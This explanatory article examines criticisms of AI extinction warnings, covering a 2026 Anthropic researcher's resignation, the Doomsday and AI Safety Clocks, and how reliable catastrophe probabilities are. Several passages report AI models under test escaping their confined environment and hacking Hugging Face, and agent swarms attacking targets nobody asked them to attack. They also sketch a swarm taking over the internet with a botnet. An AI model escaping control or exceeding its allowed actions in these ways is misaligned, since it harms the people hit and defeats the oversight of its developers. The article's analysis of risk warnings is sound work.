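# Criticisms of AI risk warnings as subjective, biased or fear-inducing, and how to evaluate them

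## What do AI risk warnings say, and what do critics object to?

An AI risk warning is a public claim that artificial intelligence may cause very large harm, up to human extinction. Philosophers and computer scientists have made such claims for decades, and in recent years staff and chief executives of the leading AI companies have joined them. Critics object that the numbers in these warnings have no sound basis, that the people who issue them have something to gain, that alarm is itself harmful, or that the technology is nowhere near capable of causing such harm. A resignation in September 2026 revived most of this argument before a much larger audience than usual.

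### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI more capable than any human, and "self-improving" refers to AI that builds its own successors. He said the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives who choose sensible phrasing for the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

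Coxon's complaint was narrower than many summaries of it. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he called the companies' safety work inadequate against the competitive pressure around it, not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

The first post had 115 million views within a day and 169 million by 13 September. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the audience for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried much the same message, at 6 million. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety from the leading companies since 2023. The message was old, but part of the background was new. That summer, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken out of their confined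 environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

The other change was that colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Outside Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, wrote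 that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Anthropic had already made a similar call in June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), so the essay was not simply an answer to Coxon. But the day after it was published, according to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They differed over the remedy. Coxon had written that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside each company,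 followed by coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments, and he explicitly said that pacing did not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, objected that alarm enriches AI companies. A month later the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, attacked the assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. He objected more to the framing than to the numbers. He argued that the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions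 no one else can understand, has come to believe it, and now presents its own genius as the source of the danger.

### Four objections, and what each one touches

The critics were not all making the same case, and an answer to one of them can leave another untouched.

Some object that the measure is arbitrary. Hubinger offered his 10% as a personal view, and paddo, who took the warning seriously, still called it "a belief, not a measurement". If Hubinger had written 3% or 30%, most readers could not have told which figure was better founded. Nolan set Hubinger's number beside a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine-learning researcher in that survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. The two 10% figures describe different events, because the survey questions covered outcomes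 short of extinction and set no ten-year limit.

A second group of critics objects that the speaker is biased. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such suspicions predate the Coxon affair. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by calling them dangerous. Interviewed for Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's call for a slowdown was genuine. The "doom marketing" charge implies that the company exaggerates its fear, whereas Giansiracusa's doubt is consistent with a company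 that may well be afraid but has no intention of stopping. Neither charge fits Coxon easily, since he left before any of his equity vested. Ball's version of the objection requires only a self-flattering professional culture, not a financial motive.

The third objection is that the warning does harm. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, judged Coxon's posts more likely to create anxiety than change, because he named no project that anyone could shut down, released no documents and proposed no legislation. Coxon had in fact suggested the temporary ban, but gave no details. Forlini also quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "fomenting fear".

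Finally, some critics argue that current AI is too limited for a catastrophe to be near. In June, critics were already accusing Anthropic of overstating what its systems could do. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

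Only one of these criticisms, the claim about the limits of AI, directly concerns whether a warning is true. If AI systems cannot acquire the abilities that a catastrophe requires within the stated time, then a warning that they will do so is false, regardless of who issues it or how it makes people feel. The charges of arbitrariness and bias concern how much weight the warning deserves as evidence. The charge of harm concerns whether and how to voice it, since even a true warning can cause useless panic, and people may take worthwhile precautions because of a mistaken one.

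An everyday example can illustrate the difference between truth and evidence, using three terms common in forecasting. A car owner wonders whether her brakes are worn. Her *subjective probability* is how strongly she believes they are, given what she knows, expressed as a number. She can base that number on a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble hers. If 20 in every 100 cars of the same age and mileage have worn brakes, 20% is a sensible starting estimate, though a class of cars from hilly towns would give a different figure. Then a mechanic tells her to replace the brakes. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable that advice is if the brakes are worn than if they are sound.

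Suppose the mechanic is an inspector with nothing to sell, who gives this advice for 90% of worn brakes and 5% of sound ones. The ratio is 90 to 5, or 18, so her starting odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, and her probability rises from 20% to about 82%. If the mechanic instead works for a garage that earns money on every repair, and gives the same advice for 90% of worn brakes and 60% of sound ones, the ratio falls to 1.5 and her probability rises only to about 27%. If the garage recommends new brakes to every customer, the ratio is 1 and her probability stays at 20%.

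In all of these cases, the mechanic's motive doesn't affect the condition of the brakes. It affects only how much the owner should change her initial belief about them. The arbitrariness and bias objections are limited in the same way, even when they succeed completely. Rejecting Hubinger's 10% figure doesn't give a reader evidence that the risk is small. It leaves her with whatever she believed before she read it, and she still needs other grounds for that belief.

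Dismissals should be weighed the same way. The official's phrase "doom loop" contains no argument about what AI can or cannot do, so it is evidence against a warning only to the extent that the official would be more likely to say it about a false warning than a true one.

The objection that present AI is limited counts far more against claims that AI will become dangerous soon than against claims that it ever will, and some of the people who warn about AI accept that today's models are limited. Hubinger added, in remarks carried by NDTV, that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei likewise thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world. He wrote that studying their alignment then would have been like studying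 human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI can progress from today's models to dangerous ones, and the weaknesses of today's models settle only part of it.

### The forms a warning takes

Warnings also differ in kind, and the objections do not hit every kind equally hard.

An index condenses many judgements into one reading, such as a clock set at some number of minutes to midnight. A probability estimate, such as Hubinger's, gives the chance of a particular event. People in the field call a person's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe their "p(doom)", often without specifying a date or a definition. Critics can object that both indexes and probabilities are arbitrary, though a probability has a fixed meaning once someone specifies the event and the period, while the clock's keepers must also define what a minute means.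 A bare percentage can still mislead by suggesting that the danger doesn't depend on what people do. Amodei made this point in November when he rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the actions of developers and governments. Forecasters can reflect this by giving several probabilities, each conditional on a different policy.

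A scenario describes how the harm would come about. In his September essay, Amodei gives one based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The great strength of such a scenario is that readers can inspect it step by step. But each uncertain step makes the whole scenario less likely. A scenario with three steps, each with an even chance given the ones before, has a 12.5% chance of happening as told, and vivid detail tends to hide this. One improbable scenario does not make the danger improbable, though, since the same harm could come about in other ways.

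Some warnings are statements signed by many experts. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A long list of signatures shows that concern is widespread in a profession, but not how likely each signatory thinks the harm is. The signatories also share employers and reading material, so their signatures are not 1,000 independent judgments.

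Insider testimony like Coxon's is most reliable about what the insider has seen and heard. In his most famous sentence, Coxon claims that the people building AI hold a certain belief and implies that the belief deserves to be taken seriously. Hubinger and Marks could confirm the first claim almost by themselves, because they are among the people building AI. They could support the second only to the extent that their beliefs respond to evidence about AI, and Ball's doubts about claimed expertise are reasonable here. A researcher who has spent several years training models has good information about what the models can do and how fast they are improving, but much less about how a society would respond to a failure or what it would take to kill everyone.

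### How bad, how likely, how soon

"Catastrophe" covers events of very different sizes. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, for instance through an irreversible loss of control to AI systems. Forecasting studies commonly define a *global catastrophe* as an event or period in which more than 10% of people die within five years. At today's population that means more than 800 million deaths, though humanity could survive and recover. Amodei's botnet would be a smaller disaster, at least at first. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails. Evidence that such a botnet is close would therefore be only indirect evidence for Hubinger's claim, which concerns the death of all humans.

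"Possible", "likely" and "soon" are also different claims. Coxon used "could", which expresses a possibility, and gave the end of the decade as the date. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" is a stronger claim, but it does not mean that extinction is likely, since someone who puts the chance at 15% still expects humanity to survive the decade. Hubinger also wrote about a longer period, the next ten years, which run to 2036. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% chance over ten years is a little over 4% by the end of 2030. That is not Hubinger's estimate, because he said "greater than" 10%, did not claim a constant rate and gave no figure for 2030. Axios nevertheless introduced him as one of three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

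Amodei's scenario changed in a similar way on the day he published it. He worried that in 6–12 months a swarm "could be capable of" taking over the internet if capabilities kept accelerating and misalignment stayed about as bad. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Berkowitz gave only the near end of the range, left out the conditions, and turned a worry about what a swarm might be able to do into a warning about what swarms might do. A critic may be right to call the shorter version alarmist without objecting to the original.

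## Are danger clocks and similar indicators arbitrary?

An index is easier to criticize as arbitrary than any other kind of warning, because it usually doesn't show how it was calculated. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American non-profit magazine, has published since 1947. Midnight on the clock stands for a human-made catastrophe. In 2024 IMD, a Swiss business school, adapted the idea for AI alone.

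### How the Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock's first setting, seven minutes to midnight, was an artistic choice rather than a calculation. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who drew the clock for a magazine cover, chose the position because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands to three minutes. The editor decided the setting until 1973, according to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018).

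Today the magazine's Science and Security Board sets the clock. In 2018 it had 19 members, among them physicists, climate scientists and experts on national security. They consult a separate board of sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates. The Science and Security Board meets in June and November and announces any change in January. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told CNN (2018) that its members judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than a year earlier, and how the present compares with the whole period since 1947.

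The clock covered only nuclear weapons until 2007, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists added climate change. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the Bulletin's latest statement, also covers engineered organisms, AI, disinformation and the rise of autocratic governments. The Bulletin set the clock to 85 seconds on 27 January 2026, the closest to midnight so far. The furthest was 17 minutes, in 1991, at the end of the Cold War.

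AI was a modest factor in the 2026 setting. The board worried about AI in military systems, AI-designed pathogens, disinformation and the repeal of an American executive order on AI safety. It did not discuss AI systems escaping human control, so the 85-second setting is not evidence for a warning like Coxon's.

### How IMD sets the AI Safety Clock

IMD's clock tracks the danger from what the school calls uncontrolled artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that excels at cognitive tasks, operates without human oversight and can act on the physical world. Midnight is the point at which such a system could do humanity serious harm.

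A team under Michael Wade, a professor of strategy, assesses how well AI systems reason and solve problems (sophistication), how far they work without human input (autonomy), and their ability to affect the world through infrastructure, social networks, robots or weapons (execution). The team also follows regulation, which could slow the clock's hands or turn them back. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the team combines desk research and expert opinion with material that a dashboard gathers from more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

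The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. It moved to 26 minutes that December, to 24 in February 2025 and to 20 in September 2025 (IMD, 2025). The February move followed the release of cheap, powerful open models such as DeepSeek's and a turn away from regulation in the United States. The September move was the largest so far, and IMD cited military uses of AI and the spread of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In March 2026, IMD moved the clock to 18 minutes (IMD, 2026), where it still stood in early September.

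### What is a minute?

Neither organisation has defined its unit. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement describes the Doomsday Clock as an indicator of the world's vulnerability to catastrophe. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) describes it as the time humanity has left to avert one. Those are different quantities, since a world could become more vulnerable and still have decades to act. In its answers to readers' questions, the Bulletin calls the clock "a metaphor", which would mean it measures neither.

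The clock's scale has also changed over time. Every move in the twentieth century was at least a full minute. The four moves since 2020 were 20, 10, 1 and 4 seconds, or 35 seconds in all. The board said that even the one-second move in 2025 should be taken as a sign of extreme danger. In 1984, when relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst in decades, the Bulletin moved the hands by a minute.

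The minutes on IMD's clock are no clearer. A month after the launch, with the clock at 29 minutes to midnight, Wade wrote in TIME that if uncontrolled AI was on the horizon, "we are now about halfway there". That fits a scale that begins at 11 p.m., though he didn't explain why it should begin there. On the same scale, 18 minutes to midnight would put humanity 70% of the way. The hands also moved 11 minutes in the first 18 months, and at that rate they would reach midnight in the late summer of 2028. IMD rejects this kind of forecast and calls its clock a signal of trends. But if a minute is neither a share of the distance nor a length of time, readers can learn from "18 minutes" only that IMD is more worried than it was at 20.

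### How do events become minutes?

Some of the best criticism of the Doomsday Clock appeared on the Bulletin's own website. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes how a Stanford student ethics team spent hours in the magazine's archives trying to learn how the board reaches its number. Bronson had told an earlier critic, the psychologist Steven Pinker, to familiarise himself with the board's "painstaking and serious process", but the students couldn't work out what that process was. Their captain, Sarah Yribarren, concluded that the board had thought carefully, worked out the general mood and "put a number for the vibe". She wanted a codebook showing how many seconds each event was worth. Asked for her own setting, she laughed and suggested about four minutes. The Bulletin publishes nothing that would show whether her setting or the official 100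 seconds was wrong.

IMD names its inputs but not how it combines them, and the choice of formula can matter more than the data. Suppose a panel scores AI at 9 out of 10 for sophistication, 9 for autonomy and 1 for execution. Averaging the scores gives 63% of the maximum, while multiplying them gives 8%. IMD holds that even a sophisticated and autonomous system poses limited risk if it cannot carry out its plans, which favours something like multiplication. Without the formula, readers can't tell whether the team follows that reasoning.

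The published reasons don't fill the gap. In September 2025 IMD justified a four-minute move partly by saying that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". In March 2026 it used the same words for the defining shift of the following period, and moved the hands another two minutes. The spread of agents may have continued, but readers can't check whether IMD counted one development twice. The March explanation also mentions layoffs and the exposure of women's jobs to automation, which are important but have no obvious bearing on whether AI escapes control.

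The lack of a rule also makes charges of political judgement hard to answer. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the Doomsday Clock Is Wrong* (2020) accused the Bulletin of blaming the United States for tensions that its adversaries had caused. It pointed out that the hands stayed still in 2016, under President Obama, although North Korea tested two nuclear weapons that year. This example is weaker than it looks, because the board normally moves the clock only in January, and in January 2017, in its first announcement after the second test, it moved the hands half a minute closer. But Donald Trump had just taken office, and the board's reasons included his remarks about nuclear weapons, so a suspicious reader could count that move as evidence for Heritage's charge.

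The Bulletin takes sides on policy. In the 2026 statement, its board urges Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy". Heritage has policy commitments too, including support for the nuclear modernisation programme that the Bulletin wants to limit. Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objected that a subsidiary of NEOM, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city, funds Wade's position at IMD. None of this proves that either clock is wrong, but unless a clock follows a published rule, readers can't check whether politics or money moved its hands and have to trust the people who set it.

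### The Cuban missile crisis

Critics of the Doomsday Clock most often cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, but the clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight, where it had been since 1960. In 1963 the Bulletin moved it back to twelve minutes.

The Bulletin has a good answer to the first half of this. Rabinowitch wrote that he meant the clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle. The editors also knew too little during the crisis to judge it, according to an FAQ carried by the peace-studies network TRANSCEND. Even a hostile column, UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020), granted that the crisis began and ended too quickly for the clock to respond. Bronson defended the second half in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'*. She said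 that by the time the Bulletin reconsidered the setting, the fright had driven both governments into serious arms control talks. The first result of those talks was the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

*Five to* (2007), a post on the history blog Airminded, observed that the clock makes the 1960s look like the sanest period before the early 1990s. Yet a serious two-way nuclear war became possible only in the 1960s. In the 1950s, when the clock stood at two or three minutes to midnight, the Soviet Union had few strategic warheads. The defence that the clock ignores short crises doesn't answer this harder objection, which concerns the long-run trend. The Bulletin could reply that war became less likely in the 1960s even as its potential scale grew. That may be true, but the clock gives only one reading, so it can't show likelihood and scale moving in opposite directions.

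Infrequent updates are also a practical problem. If much of the danger of nuclear war falls within a few days of crisis, an annual reading will miss the most dangerous days. The same could happen with AI. In March 2026 IMD named signs that might lead it to move its clock again, including AI systems coordinating with one another and agents running continuously across organisations with little supervision. The Hugging Face attack came to light that summer, but because IMD set no thresholds for these signs, nobody outside the school can say whether the attack warranted moving the clock.

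### The defence that a clock is only a symbol

Most defenders would say that these criticisms treat a symbol as a measurement. IMD (2024) called its first reading "a symbolic representation", and the school says it wants to raise awareness and start constructive discussion, not cause alarm. Vaidyanathan, who worked for a member of the Bulletin's board, made a good case for symbols. Nuclear risk combines very low probabilities with enormous consequences, and governments manipulate how others perceive it. His attempt at a more faithful image, a game of Russian roulette crossed with a Mexican standoff, took him five minutes to explain, while a clock needs no explanation.

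That is a fair defence of the clock as a picture, but it does not cover the comparisons that the clock's keepers make with it. In 2020 the Bulletin's board declared the international security situation more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War". That factual claim may be right, but the clock can't support it unless the readings for both periods measure the same thing. Wade made a stronger claim for his own clock in TIME, where he denied that it was alarmism and said that it was "based on hard data". The data about AI products and laws may be hard enough, but the step from those data to 29 minutes is a judgement, as IMD more or less admits in its account of its method.

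Whether the clocks start useful discussion is a separate question that researchers could test. Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to systematically study how its clock changes the public's perception of nuclear risk.

### Five tests for an indicator

The objections suggest five things to ask of any risk indicator:

- **A defined quantity.** Readers should know what would be different in the world if the reading were twice as high. The Bulletin's 2026 statement includes a figure of this kind: carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has reached 150% of its preindustrial level.
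- **A published rule.** An outsider with the same inputs should be able to reproduce the reading.
- **Agreement between independent raters.** Where the rule leaves room for judgement, two groups that see the same evidence and don't confer should arrive at similar readings. They could still share a mistake, but wide disagreement would show that the reading depends on who sits on the panel.
- **A check against past events.** High readings should coincide with periods that were dangerous on other evidence. For catastrophes that have never happened, only near misses and smaller accidents can serve, so even a good indicator can pass only in part.
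- **A stated condition for moving back.** If the keepers would move the hands forward whatever happened, a forward move is no evidence of danger.

The table shows how they apply to the two clocks and, for contrast, to a plain count of reported AI incidents, such as one from a database of accidents and misuse.

| Test | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock | Count of reported AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
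| Defined quantity | No. Descriptions range from vulnerability to time left | No. IMD describes midnight but not a minute | Yes, if the compilers define an incident |
| Published rule | No. Two guiding questions and written reasons | No. Three named inputs, no weights or formula | Yes, if they publish their criteria for inclusion |
| Agreement between raters | Unknown. The board issues one joint setting | Unknown. IMD publishes no individual scores | Easy to test, by having two people sort the same reports |
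| Check against past events | Poor for the 1960s, better for the end of the Cold War | Too new for a long check | Possible for ordinary harms, not for an unprecedented catastrophe |
| Condition for moving back | Partial. The board lists helpful actions but not their effect, and has moved the hands back eight times | Partial. Regulation could reverse the hands, but IMD gives no threshold and has never moved them back | Yes. The count falls when fewer reports arrive |

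The Doomsday Clock seems slightly less arbitrary than IMD's clock, mainly because its keepers have moved it back in response to good news, most recently in 2010. IMD has moved its clock four times, always forward, but AI grew more capable throughout that period, so an unbiased indicator might also have moved only forward.

The incident count is the best of these indicators in theory, but it has a serious weakness because it counts only reported incidents. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur every year, and the share reported rises from 10% to 20% as journalists take more interest. The count doubles from 100 to 200 although nothing has become more dangerous. The count can also fall misleadingly if companies stop disclosing failures. A simple count also gives a chatbot's bad legal advice the same weight as the Hugging Face attack, and a low total is little evidence about the risk of a disaster that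 would be the first of its kind.

Arithmetic also doesn't make an indicator sound if it's unclear what the indicator measures. Bureau of AI's *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026) scored AI's takeover at 40.5 out of 100, up 0.8 points in a month, and projected that human control would end in December 2031. That was a month later than the previous issue's projection, even though the score had risen, because it had been rising more slowly. The decimal point and the named month suggest a precision that nobody has for such an event.

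The exact readings of both clocks are therefore arbitrary, in the sense that equally careful experts could have chosen different ones and no one could have proved them wrong. The direction of a move gives some information, because it shows whether a panel that follows the subject thinks matters have got better or worse. The written reasons give more, because readers can check each one. An expert's stated probability of a specified catastrophe has a defined meaning, which a clock reading lacks, although IMD calls such probabilities speculative opinions and presents its clock as more rigorous.

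Both organisations could easily run the test of agreement. IMD already argues that combining assessments works best when each assessor works independently, so it could publish the separate scores. The Bulletin could split its board in two, give each half the same evidence and publish both settings. If one half chose 60 seconds to midnight and the other chose 120, readers would have reason to give little weight to a four-second move.

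## Can anyone put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the extinction estimates people cite in debates about AI are clearly defined but still guesses. They wrote that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence. They think a 10% chance of extinction from AI deserves the same response.

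They object to basing government policy on these forecasts, but not to scholars or companies making them for their own use. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may reasonably doubt the danger, and it owes them an explanation. A probability alone doesn't provide one, even if it later turns out to be right.

### Past frequencies, models and judgement

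Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic: the frequency of similar past events, a model of how the event would happen, or the forecaster's own judgement.

Car insurers use past frequencies, and choosing a different reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, might change their estimates by 20%. The choice is harder in politics. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed about to in 2015, but a forecaster could still compare a Greek exit with past failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

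Some researchers still think it is worth trying to estimate a probability. Zach Freitas-Groff's essay on reference classes for an AI takeover shared second prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful, and in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* he uses the name "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side answers the other's base rate with a different one. Choosing between the base rates takes arguments about AI itself, which the base rates were supposed to make unnecessary. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't yet even list the catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities, and that they tend to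 look only for dangers that resemble past ones.

Forecasters can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event if they have a model of what causes it. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin global agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI would need, based on guesses about the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find those guesses far weaker than the assumptions about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control. Even a forecaster with a good model has to allow for the chance that it is wrong, and that chance can't be calculated from the model.

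Plentiful data don't always help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the frequency of attacks falls regularly as the death toll rises. If the trend continued up to the world's population, the chance of a terrorist attack causing human extinction in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. titotal advises against taking this seriously, because the trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls and the extrapolation extends it by a further factor of ten million. A slight downward bend in the trend would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. A similar exercise with deaths caused by AI would probably also give a tiny number, but it would describe past systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

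That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's intuition still needs some basis in frequencies or theory, and that calling the result subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. The estimates also vary widely. In one survey that titotal reproduces, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

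titotal gives several reasons for this spread. One is that small probabilities have no natural floor. A person who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can at least rule out 20 billion, but nothing comparable stops a guess about extinction from being wrong by a factor of a million. People also mistake a high number for a modest one. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his humility has made him wrong by a factor of 700. The wording of a question can also move answers enormously, and one prominent person's guess can become the moderate position for a whole community.

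Other mistakes push estimates down. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the race into six stages and gave Trump an even chance of surviving each one. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, so the true chance was probably much higher. titotal's list therefore explains well why estimates differ so much, but it doesn't show that they are too high on average. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high, mainly because worried people are more likely to enter the field.

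### What a track record can show

A forecaster who can't explain a probability might instead point to a record of good forecasts. Forecasters build such a record with a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts get lower scores.

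Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decade and another gives 0.1%.

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the catastrophe happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ln 0.90 = −0.105 | ln 0.10 = −2.303 |
| 0.1% | ln 0.999 = −0.001 | ln 0.001 = −6.908 |

If no catastrophe happens, the second forecaster scores better by about a tenth of a point. The likelihood ratio is 0.999/0.90, or about 1.11, so a reader who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the second by only about 53% to 47%. Ten decades in a row without a catastrophe would give a ratio of 2.8, and it would take almost three centuries to reach 20. A catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by 100 to 1, but if it were human extinction, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

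The forum essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* turns this into a general argument. Another year without disaster fits both the view that AI will kill everyone and the view that it won't, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and people keep the beliefs they started with. A reader objected that astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could still work out what an approaching moon-sized object would do. The author agreed but replied that everyone in that case accepts the same physics, whereas in the AI debate people disagree about the mechanism itself.

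That is a useful distinction, but the essay goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement unchanged. If the first forecaster repeated the 10% forecast every decade, a thousand years without a catastrophe would be about 34,000 times more probable under the second forecaster's view. The claim holds only for pessimists who set no date for a catastrophe or keep postponing it.

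Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better records on other questions wouldn't help much. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of each event, but G never gives a forecast below 1%, and so overstates the chance of anything rarer. With the logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

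Those figures depend on how the test works. F and G differ on only 1% of the questions, and because each answers a different set, luck on the other 99% hides the difference. If both answered the same questions, that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Such a test would be a lot of work but possible. It still couldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting rare floods or resignations can also forecast the effects of superintelligence well, so Narayanan and Kapoor's broader point about unlike events still holds.

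Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to pick a figure near the top of their range. But someone who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05%, which is also the probability that makes a bet fair. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards the mean, but suggest that the median may better capture what a person believes. For a single yes-or-no event, the mean is the correct probability, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

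### Why give a number at all?

Supporters of forecasting reply that people make claims about the future anyway, and that numbers make those claims easier to examine. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" might mean 1% or one in a billion. Changes in people's estimates can also show why they disagree. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 10%, and then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a national power grid. If the first expert's estimate rises to 1% and the second's only to 11%, the second had probably already expected such an attack, while the first had not.

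Forecasts can also show a change in danger more clearly than a series of articles. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. When people publish numbers, the results can expose their mistakes, and a commentator who is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves loses some authority on where it is heading.

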